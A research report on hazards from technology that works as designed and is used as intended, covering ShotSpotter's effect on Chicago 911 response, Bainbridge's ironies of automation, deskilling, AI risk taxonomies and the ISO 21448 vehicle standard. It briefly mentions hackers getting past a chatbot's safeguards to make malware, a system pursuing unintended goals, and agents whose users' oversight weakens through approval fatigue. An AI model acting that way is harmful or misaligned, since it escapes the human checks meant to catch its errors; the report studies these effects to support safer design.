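# Hazards that arise when a system works as designed and is used as intended

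## What these hazards are and how they differ from failure and misuse

Some technologies cause harm even when they work as designed and people use them as intended. The harm comes from changes the technology causes around it, often in how its users behave, rather than from a failure or misuse. Engineers have studied these hazards in aircraft, cars and industrial plants for decades, and the hazards now matter for artificial intelligence too. They have no single established name, so this report uses "intended-use hazard" as a working label.

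### A gunfire detector in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on streetlights and buildings. Software picks out sounds that are probably gunfire and locates their source. A reviewer at the company checks each detection, and the police then send officers. Chicago introduced it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The aim was to send police to shootings that nobody reports. By one estimate, residents call in only about 12% of gunfire.

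ShotSpotter worked at least partly as intended. A Northeastern University study found that it helped police reach shootings faster and seize more guns, though gun crime did not fall (reported by WBEZ, 2024).

ShotSpotter slowed the police response to other emergencies. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, the economists Topper and Ferrazares (2024) tracked response times as the system went live in one district after another, comparing those districts with ones that did not yet have it or never got it. ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, which took up roughly 75 hours of officers' time and doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. Each alert had the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls (Priority 1) and went to the same officers. For those calls, dispatchers now took about a minute longer (23%) to find a free officer, and officers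 arrived about two minutes later (13%). Arrests became 9% less likely, though only about 3% of the calls end in an arrest. The version that Topper and Ferrazares published in 2026 reports nearly the same changes for calls unrelated to gunfire (22%, 13% and 9%).

The pattern of the delays suggests that workload caused them. The dispatch delay was 27% on days when a district had fewer officers on duty than usual and 14% on better-staffed days. Each extra ShotSpotter dispatch added about six seconds to a district's average dispatch time that day. During the daytime shift, when alerts are fewer, officers arrived hardly any later than before. Arrival times are missing for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch figure is more reliable than the arrival figure.

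Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which allows a rough check of whether responses sped up without them. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Responses to urgent calls sped up by 2.36 minutes in the police beats that used to have sensors and by 1.10 minutes in the rest. SoundThinking, the manufacturer, objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this is only a descriptive before-and-after comparison. Robert Vargas, who led the analysis, conceded that it did not aim to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The comparison supports little more than the direction of the earlier estimates.

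Whether ShotSpotter worked as designed is disputed. The company claims 97% accuracy, which nobody had independently tested when Topper and Ferrazares wrote, and Chicago's mayor has called the system unreliable, as WTTW News reported in *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). If many alerts were false, part of the delay should be classed as failure. But better detection alone would not have removed the problem, because correct alerts also take officers away from other calls, probably for longer than false ones do. Officers spent about 20 minutes on the average ShotSpotter alert, compared with about 65 minutes on a gun-related 911 call before the system was introduced.

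### Hazard, harm, risk, fault and misuse

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines most of the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Writers on AI usually count other losses as harm too, such as lost income or liberty.

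In Chicago the hazard was the steady loss of officers' time. The harm would be, for example, an injury that got worse because the police came late, and the risk depends on how often that happened and how severe the results were. Topper and Ferrazares measured delays and arrests but not injuries, so their study is much better evidence for the hazard than for the amount of harm. They do show how the delays could plausibly lead to harm, since police reached calls for emergency medical services 69 seconds later, and Chicago's ambulance crews wait for police if the scene may be dangerous.

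A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system depart from its specification, such as a dead microphone or a bug in the code. Intended use follows the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. Misuse is any other use, whether or not it is malicious. ISO and IEC single out "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. They tell standards writers to plan for it as well as for intended use, so suppliers cannot treat all misuse as the customer's responsibility.

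### The four combinations

The cases are classified by whether the system worked as designed and whether people used it as intended. All the examples below except ShotSpotter come from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of reported AI incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study also includes ShotSpotter, but the account here comes from another source.

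| | People use it as intended | People misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system works as designed** | Intended-use hazard: ShotSpotter alerts draw Chicago police away from 911 calls | Misuse: members of the forum 4chan use ElevenLabs' voice generator to make fake celebrities speak hatefully |
| **The system does not work as designed** | Failure: a program that sets home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas mishandles conditions such as cerebral palsy and gets the hours wrong for over 19% of them | Failure and misuse together: hackers get past a chatbot's safeguards and have it write malware |

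Debugging and accuracy tests deal with failure, while access limits, content filters and security work deal with misuse. Neither set of measures would have helped the Chicago caller waiting for a police car, because that case belongs in the top left cell.

The boundaries of that cell are debatable. ISO's (2022) standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) covers hazards in road vehicles that have no fault, and it treats a driver's inattention as reasonably foreseeable misuse. Yet a driver whose attention drifts after many uneventful hours with a driver-assistance system is doing what most people would do. An analyst can classify this as misuse or as intended use, as long as someone tests for it.

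### Where the harm comes from when nothing is wrong

A system that works as designed and is used as intended can still cause harm if its function does not suit its surroundings. Starbucks used a scheduling program that matched staff shifts to the number of customers it predicted. By Hoffmann's account, the program served the company's aim of saving costs, but workers got constantly changing shifts at short notice and could not count on a steady income. This mismatch existed from the first day, and someone could have found it before launch by asking the staff.

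These hazards can also arise because the organisation around the system changes. For example, the ShotSpotter gunshot detector gave the police department a large new stream of urgent work, and the officers who already answered 911 calls took it on.

Hazards can also arise when users adapt to a system. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps largely on its own, may ask its user for permission before it acts. This is a sensible design, and a user who reads and approves each request is using the agent as intended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. This problem, called "approval fatigue", can develop without any change in the agent.

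Real cases can mix these sources. NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, is meant to inform doctors and leave the decision to them. But many US states require doctors to consult it, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who feared for their licences came to rely heavily on the scores, and some patients in real pain lost medication they needed. Doctors used the tool differently after the law changed their situation.

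The rest of this report focuses mainly on adaptation by users, partly because it builds up slowly and is easy to miss. Even in Chicago, where the cause was simply a heavier workload, delays took several months to appear as alerts became more frequent. A habit of checking less carefully may take longer to develop, and its start can't be traced to a particular day. Adaptation also leaves little trace in incident records. Hoffmann notes that harms such as overreliance on AI in education rarely show up as separate events that a database could log.

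Even thorough testing of the system alone cannot reveal this kind of hazard either. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 5 of every 100 tasks and its user catches four out of five, so one error gets through. A new version makes errors in only 2 of every 100 tasks, but the user has come to trust it and now catches only one in four, so an average of 1.5 errors get through. A benchmark would correctly record a 60% drop in errors, but the people who depend on the work would be worse off. To detect this, evaluators would also have to measure how many errors the user catches, and do so more than once.

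### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge examined why automation so often enlarges the problems with human operators that it is supposed to remove. She wrote about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

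A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be hard, above all taking control when something has gone wrong. The operator no longer does the easy tasks that used to surround the hard ones.

The operator also loses the practice needed for the hard tasks. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over, just when the work requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Someone who has to step in suddenly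 also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of 1983, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators would never have had those skills.

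Finally, automation leaves the operator to monitor the system, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm system can take over the monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

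Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of its claims apply to AI better than others. The half-hour limit comes from watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Reading an AI system's draft or code is a busier task, so the limit does not transfer directly. The loss of practice carries over more easily, since it depends only on the machine doing work that a person used to do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts the same three steps and cites research that finds them in office work with generative AI, where the job shifts from writing to checking. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's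 studies, many of them about other kinds of automation, so the claim still needs to be tested for any particular AI system.

Four changes in people are worth testing for:

- More risk-taking: people who feel that a system protects them take chances they would otherwise avoid, and so use up some or all of the safety it adds.
- Less watching: people check a system less closely because it is usually right, and, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out, they can go on reviewing and approving an agent's actions while hardly attending to the details.
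- Lost skill: people become worse at doing the task themselves, a decline that researchers in Poland reported among doctors who had got used to AI help with colonoscopies.
- Weaker oversight: the people responsible for supervising an AI system become less able to judge or stop it, and may come to rely on other AI tools to tell them what it is doing.

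## Deciding which class a hazard belongs to

When a driver stops watching the road or a doctor loses a skill, the problem is usually recorded as something else, such as a crash, a missed tumour or a complaint. Someone then has to decide whether the harm came from a failure, from misuse or from ordinary use of a working system. That decision determines who looks for a remedy and where they look.

### Four questions

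Four questions, taken in order, sort most cases:

1. Did the system depart from its specification?
2. Did anyone depart from the intended use?
3. Did people's behaviour change after the system arrived?
4. Would the harm remain if neither the system nor its user were at fault?

A yes to question 1 points to failure, and a yes to question 2 points to misuse. The analyst should continue after either answer, because one case can have several causes. Hoffmann describes how the British government cancelled thousands of immigrants' visas after voice-recognition software was used to check for cheating in an English test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged results. The software was plainly failing, but an analyst who stopped at question 1 would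 repair it without fixing the review process that had let its errors through.

Question 1 is harder to answer for AI than for a brake or a bridge. Chatbot providers often warn that the system makes mistakes, and taken literally, that warning puts almost any wrong answer within the specification. It helps to compare the system's performance with what its provider claims. If a detector misses one growth in twenty and its documentation states that rate, the misses are a performance limit, not a fault. Other systems follow their instructions literally but defeat the purpose of those instructions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls this misalignment, meaning that the system works "exactly as programmed" but pursues goals that people did not want. For classification, misalignment belongs with failure because the system is what needs fixing.

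The answer to question 2 depends on the provider's instructions and claims. When instructions require something ordinary people cannot keep up, such as hours of unbroken attention, the analyst should record a lapse as reasonably foreseeable misuse and still go on to question 4.

Answering question 3 requires comparing people who have the system with either the same people before it arrived or similar people who do not have it. It also takes time, because habits change slowly. If the answer is no, the system may still be harmful. Starbucks' scheduling program, for example, hurt workers even though their habits did not change. The question separates such cases from adaptation, which needs different tests.

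Question 4 is a thought experiment that works only if the standards for a faultless system and a faultless user are modest. A faultless system performs as specified, including its stated error rate. A faultless user is an ordinary competent person who tries to follow the instructions but has normal limits on attention and memory. If the harm would still occur under those conditions, the hazard is an intended-use hazard, even if something else also went wrong.

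### A driver, a clinician and a student

Many cars can steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises. Suppose a driver has used such a system for months, has got into the habit of looking away, and hits a stationary lorry of a kind that the manual says the system may not detect. The system met its specification. The driver's behaviour had changed over those months and departed from the intended use, since the manual also says to watch the road. Question 4 is the difficult one, because a driver whose attention never lapsed would have braked, but many ordinary drivers would not have. The case is therefore both foreseeable misuse, which is how ISO 21448 treats it, and an intended-use hazard.

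The carmaker can contribute substantially to a crash. Hoffmann reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found many crashes in which the car's system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. NHTSA also attributed drivers' complacency partly to manufacturers' design choices.

The clinician is easier to classify. A doctor uses software that marks suspicious growths during colonoscopies, and after some months finds fewer growths when working without it. The software worked, and the doctor used it for the purpose the hospital bought it for. The answer to question 3 is yes, but only provisionally, because the Polish study behind this example was observational and other changes could have contributed to the decline. The answer to question 4 is clearly yes, because a detector that never erred would deprive the doctor of just as much practice.

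When a student hands coursework to a chatbot, it is misuse if the teacher has forbidden it, and intended use if the teacher allows it or the provider advertises the chatbot for schoolwork. The student may learn equally little either way, even if every answer is correct. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers in which those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The effect was stronger in people who used the AI passively, so whether users learn less needs to be checked for each way of using a system.

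Better technology could in principle solve the driver's problem, since a car that never needed help would not need a supervisor. More accurate answers would not give the student any practice. The clinician's loss would still matter to patients unless the software were always available and always right.

### Where the published taxonomies put these cases

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They defined accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse as unethical use, most clearly by someone malicious. They argued that both terms focus attention on the last step before the harm, and proposed adding a structural perspective on how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one account, which historians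 still debate, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Structural risk is a similar idea, but it covers only some intended-use hazards. On the structural view, the risk would stay much the same if any one actor behaved differently. That fits a student whose classmates get better marks by using AI, because abstaining then puts the student at a disadvantage. It fits the other two cases poorly, since a single carmaker can reduce the risk by redesigning its handover, and a single hospital can do so by scheduling practice. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk and not a separate category, which would mean the term was never meant to sort cases.

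The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of skill comes under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy. In that section, autonomy means people's capacity to set their own goals and act on them, which requires competence. The section therefore covers weaker critical thinking and automation bias as well as emotional dependence on chatbots. It cites the loss of skill among clinicians, and an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort.

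"Systemic" is an odd label for these effects. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as the result of widespread deployment across society, but a doctor would lose practice even if only one hospital used the software. The label reflects how large the total harm could become more than what causes it. The EU AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Grey and Segerie also use the label for these effects, listing "enfeeblement", people's dependence on AI for mental work they used to do themselves, as a systemic risk.

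Hoffmann's study for CSET sorts incidents by six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a system that works as intended does damage because of the setting it is used in. Integration harm is the closest match to an intended-use hazard in any of these taxonomies, but Hoffmann puts inattentive drivers under failures of human oversight and mentions homework as an example of misuse without malice.

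To check the six mechanisms, Hoffmann applied them to a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. AI failure played a part in 89 of them. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved or what its developer built it for. One incident can count under several mechanisms. The sample is a poor guide to how common intended-use hazards are, because the database depends on press reports, which disproportionately cover striking events. Hoffmann expects the database to understate integration harm, and the study also leaves out gradual harms.

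The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from earlier frameworks, more than 1,600 of them according to Grey and Segerie, and sorts them in two ways. One scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It does not record whether the system met its specification, so it can classify a program's wrong diagnosis and a doctor's overreliance on a correct one in much the same way. The other scheme sorts risks into seven subject areas. All three cases fit under human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance and the loss of human agency.

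La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, built a taxonomy for AI agents at work. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and had it write up to five risks for each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. About 21% of these describe "capability erosion", mostly workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The agent assists a worker in 97% of the capability-erosion scenarios and replaces one in the rest.

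The 21% is a share of the scenarios the model generated, not a rate of harm. It partly reflects the prompt, which told the model to consider how people interact with agents. A group of 45 workers rated a sample of the scenarios at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible scenario can still be rare. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the small share of societal risks (0.4%) to their method, which started from single job tasks. The large shares may also reflect that method. When drawing up the categories, the team also used 222 reported incidents and 11 documented agent failures.

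The table shows where each taxonomy puts the three cases. Hoffmann mentions the driver and homework cases, and Bengio and colleagues mention the clinician case. The other entries come from applying the published definitions.

| Taxonomy | Driver stops watching | Clinician loses skill | Student learns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | No clear place | No clear place | Structure, if competition drives the use |
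| Bengio and colleagues | Out of scope (general-purpose AI only) | Systemic risk: human autonomy | Systemic risk: human autonomy |
| Grey and Segerie | No clear place | Systemic risk: enfeeblement | Systemic risk: enfeeblement |
| Hoffmann | Failure of human oversight | Integration harm, but too gradual for the incident data | Misuse without malice, or out of scope |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human-computer interaction | Human-computer interaction | Human-computer interaction |
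| La Malfa and colleagues | Out of scope (computer-based job tasks only) | Capability erosion | Out of scope |

People may not use a suitable category even when one exists. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify five agent risks each. With the MIT repository's subject areas, 52% of the answers went into one category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The test compared La Malfa and colleagues' own taxonomy with others and covered all kinds of agent risk, so it doesn't measure how often people misclassify a loss of skill. The result does suggest, though, that people choose "failure" when they are unsure.

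### Misleading labels: "misuse" and "accident"

Security research uses "misuse" for deliberate wrongdoing such as fraud, but human factors research uses it for over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), a standard paper on how people work with machines, gives the example of failing to monitor an automated system. The driver is a clear case of misuse in this sense, and so is a conscientious doctor who trusts a reliable tool slightly too much. The paper uses a separate word, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a task without regard for the effect on the people involved. A search for "misuse" across both literatures will therefore return work on tired pilots as well as on fraud.

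The EU AI Act (2024) defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" resembles the one from ISO and IEC but also covers interaction with other systems. The provider therefore largely decides where the line in question 2 falls. For example, if the manual says that users must verify every output, using an output without verifying it becomes misuse.

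The Act limits what a provider can gain from such a sentence. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and enable human supervisors to stay aware of automation bias. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Users of the forum LessWrong have disputed whether "accident" already covers these harms. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about risks to human survival, but its argument applies more widely. Krueger expects most such harm to come from negligent deployment by people who should have known better. He objects to "misuse" because it wrongly suggests that these people wanted the harm, and to "accident" because it excuses them by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen it.

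Rohin Shah replied that when a company has released a product, "accident" implies that the company is at fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" excuses people, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that "accident" suggests developers only need to take more care, when incentives push them towards less caution. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep "accident" for any outcome the designers did not want, but agreed that some hazards are neither accidents nor misuse.

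Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" means. If an accident is any loss that nobody wanted, as in aviation, the word covers the driver's crash and perhaps even the clinician's lost skill. But it also covers brake failures, so calling a loss an accident no longer indicates whether anything was wrong with the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents more narrowly, as harm from unintended system behaviour, and under that definition none of the three cases is an accident.

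Blame is better treated as a separate question. A comment under Whittlestone's post borrows a scale from law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident (a chance nobody could have been expected to know about). An intended-use hazard can move along this scale while the system stays the same. A vendor of colonoscopy software might have pleaded ignorance of deskilling in 2020, but that is much harder now that the Polish researchers have published their results.

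### Who has to act

Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that each way of describing a risk implies a different remedy. Calling it misuse suggests that a user should be deterred or locked out, while calling it an accident suggests that an engineer should have been more careful.

If the driver's crash is classed only as misuse, the remedy is a sterner warning or a fine, and the next driver's attention will drift in the same way. Classing it only as a failure will lead engineers to train the car to recognise lorries, which helps but also gives drivers more uneventful hours in which to stop watching the road. If it is also classed as an intended-use hazard, the carmaker must test how long ordinary people keep watching and whether they can take over in time.

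The clinician has broken no rule and the software has no bug, so classifying the hazard as misuse or malfunction gives no one a task. Classifying it as a systemic risk assigns it to governments and professional bodies, which can set training requirements but act slowly. The hospital is better placed to act because it decides who works with the software and how often, and it can measure how well its doctors do without the software. The vendor can observe many hospitals and could warn all of them.

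Classifying a student's chatbot use as "misuse" leads to rules against cheating, which don't help students who are allowed to use the chatbot. The teacher decides which work students must do unaided. The provider decides whether the chatbot answers immediately or first asks the student to make an attempt. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried the second approach by instructing a DeepSeek model to protect the user's skills and to ask questions instead of giving long answers. The model did so in three simple examples, but they did not test whether anyone learned more.

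The party that chooses a system often does not bear the harm. In La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, full automation mostly threatens the organisation, through financial losses and operational breakdowns. An agent that assists a worker more often threatens the worker, whose skills fade. An employer that lists only the risks to itself could miss the harm to workers.

### Do the taxonomies leave these harms out?

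Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety work has overlooked deskilling and chatbot addiction. To support this, they searched two sets of texts for keywords. The first contained technical reports, model cards and similar documents for about 30 releases in seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. In these documents, developers regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content and factual errors, and paid growing attention to cyberattacks and weapons. They discussed deskilling and addiction far less.

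The second set contained the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine learning and language processing conferences. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, of which more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety. Ten dealt with cognitive or mental health. The search found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction.

A keyword search can return zero results even when relevant papers exist. The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so a paper about automation bias or complacency could match none of them. The title of the study of novice software engineers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, doesn't match any of them either. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked the matches in company documents by hand but could not do so for thousands of conference papers. They also counted any discussion of a topic in a company document, so a passing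 sentence counted the same as a full experiment.

The choice of conferences matters even more. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite the colonoscopy study, from a medical journal, and a survey of critical thinking among office workers, from a conference on human-computer interaction, but their search covered neither venue. Their result is therefore good evidence that deskilling is a marginal subject where technical AI researchers publish, though it is weak evidence about research as a whole.

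Taxonomies mostly do include these harms, despite the broader claim that they leave them out. Every taxonomy in the table covers at least one of the three cases, and most have a category that fits the clinician's case. La Malfa and colleagues compared their categories with ten earlier classifications, and capability erosion is not among the main gaps they report.

The analysis behind these categories is thin, however. The *International AI Safety Report* has about 26 pages on malicious use and about seven on human autonomy, and much of those seven concerns companion chatbots and mental health. Its evidence on lost skill is a few studies, and Bengio and colleagues say more are needed. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in this context, little access to data on how people use chatbots, and few long-term studies. Hoffmann names gradual harms but excludes them,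 and La Malfa and colleagues mainly offer scenarios.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including commercial incentives and the influence of regulation, though they admit that the list is based largely on their own perception. Another of their reasons is that evaluators can find toxic language in a single answer but can detect damage to a person's abilities only across many conversations.

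## Finding the hazards before release

Evaluators can test only for hazards that somebody has thought of. Hazard analysis means listing those hazards in advance, preferably while the design can still change. With the older methods, analysts start from a failure, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor, and work out what would happen next. This approach proved too narrow once cars began to brake and steer by themselves, so car makers now have a separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault.

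### Why car makers needed a second standard

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers functional safety, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers following the standard list the ways a function could malfunction. They rate each resulting hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control it. The ratings determine how strictly the engineers must develop and test the parts involved.

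This work assumes that the car is safe as long as it does what its designers specified. That is a fair assumption for power steering, but not for a camera that has to recognise pedestrians. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual lighting because its developers never expected such lighting. The camera has no fault, so a second, identical camera, which is a common protection against faults, would probably miss the same pedestrian.

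ISO first covered such cases in a 2019 specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It was meant mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, where the driver must supervise throughout. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022 and covers all levels of automation, including cars that need no driver.

The central term in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, is "functional insufficiency", which can take two forms. The specification may omit something, such as how the car should respond to an uncommon road sign. Or the technology may have a limit, such as the range of a sensor.

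### Scope and exclusions

ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for an accurate picture of the situation. It covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, as well as remote operators and back offices whose influence on the vehicle can create a hazard.

ISO excludes:

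- faults that ISO 26262 covers
- cybersecurity threats
- hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor
- physical and chemical dangers such as fire, smoke, heat, electric shock, radiation, released energy and toxic, flammable or reactive materials, unless the intended function directly causes them
- deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse"

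The standard is also not meant for existing systems that engineers already have trusted ways to test, such as airbags and stability control.

ISO is revising *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The project began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, and study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's entry for the new edition. The listed scope still uses the 2022 wording. ISO is also drafting a counterpart for diggers and similar vehicles, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*. Developers of other AI systems can use the method, but they cannot claim to comply with a standard for road vehicles.

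### The process from specification to service

One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. Its developers would begin by specifying what the system does, in which conditions it should work and what it requires of the driver.

They then identify hazardous behaviour, which here is hard braking with nothing in the way. They estimate how badly people could be hurt and whether the drivers involved could keep control. They also set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, which they can derive from traffic statistics.

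Next they look for causes. The functional insufficiency is that the software does not distinguish signs from vehicles accurately enough. Harm requires both this weakness and a triggering condition, which is whatever brings out the weakness on a particular road, perhaps a large reflective sign just beyond a bend.

The developers can respond by improving the sensor or the software, restricting where the function works, handing control to the driver, or making a foreseeable misuse harder. A design change can create new hazards, so they update the specification and repeat the analysis.

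Testing depends on how much the developers already know. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain, the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers aim to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. For known scenarios, they test the sensors, the planning software, and the brakes and steering, first separately and then together. They can include suspected triggers, such as every type of sign that has confused the system before.

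Searching for unknown hazards takes long drives and large numbers of simulations. If dangerous braking happens at a constant average rate of once every N kilometres, the chance of seeing none in T kilometres is e^(−T/N). This chance falls to 5% when T is about three times N. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million kilometres, testers must therefore drive about three million kilometres without a case.

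That calculation holds only if the rate is constant. How often dangerous braking leads to a crash also depends on the driver, and owners in their second year of ownership may respond differently from test drivers whose job is to watch. Driving more kilometres with the same test drivers would not reveal the difference.

*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), a guide by engineers from car makers, suppliers and research institutes, includes the 2019 criteria for deciding whether to release a function after testing. Reviewers check that the tests covered every specified use case, that the car can fall back to a low-risk state, and that the acceptance criteria are strict enough to keep the risk reasonable. If they cannot confirm that the acceptance criteria are strict enough, they may still approve a conditional release, provided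 there is enough other evidence that unintended behaviour would not create unreasonable risk. Otherwise the guide recommends rejecting the release and improving the function.

The 2022 standard added a chapter on operation, when the maker watches for new problems and decides what to do about them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the process for assuming that developers can specify a system completely enough to reach acceptable risk before deployment. This assumption is especially doubtful for human behaviour that develops only after deployment.

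### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO uses "misuse" more narrowly in this standard than in the general safety guide it publishes with IEC. The word still includes unintentional actions, but not tampering or attempts to cause harm.

Direct misuse can cause the car to behave dangerously. For example, if a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, the car may fail to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the result worse without affecting the car's behaviour. A driver who falls asleep cannot correct the car's mistakes, and a passenger who has undone the seat belt is more likely to be badly hurt.

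Indirect misuse usually leads to harm only in combination with other problems. ISO gives the example of a level 2 car whose camera checks whether the driver is attentive. Harm occurs only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is too inattentive to correct it, and the camera misses the inattention. The camera's miss is also a functional insufficiency, so the manufacturer has to address it and cannot simply blame the driver.

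### Where gradual change fits

Over-trust fits this scheme as a form of indirect misuse, since ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system. An example is a driver who trusts the car a little more each month and eventually stops watching.

A driver who follows the instructions but gets worse at driving is much harder to classify. Suppose someone watches the road as the manual requires, but reacts clumsily in an emergency after a year of hardly ever steering. This isn't misuse, because the driver is using the car as intended. There is also no hazard in ISO's sense unless the car itself behaves dangerously, because the standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". If the car does behave dangerously, the lost skill counts only as a reason the driver couldn't control it. If the driver switches the system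 off and crashes for lack of practice, the definition doesn't cover the case.

The standard leaves some room to consider how users change over time. Triggering conditions can build up gradually. The overview of causes includes badly designed interfaces that leave users confused, overloaded or inattentive, listed separately from misuse. Analysts also consider intended use when they identify hazardous events, so they could assume that a compliant driver will be worse at taking over after a year. But the definitions do not require them to make that estimate for more than one point in time, and no heading in the standard mentions users changing.

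Cao and colleagues read the scope more broadly. In their code, they ask whether a developer's assessment of SOTIF risks covers indirect and unintended effects, and give behavioural adaptation after "a long-term automated driving task" as an example. That phrase could mean months of ownership or one long drive. Another, clearer question is whether developers are investigating long-term effects on driving skill, trust and misuse, and in the explanation they tell developers to keep monitoring real users.

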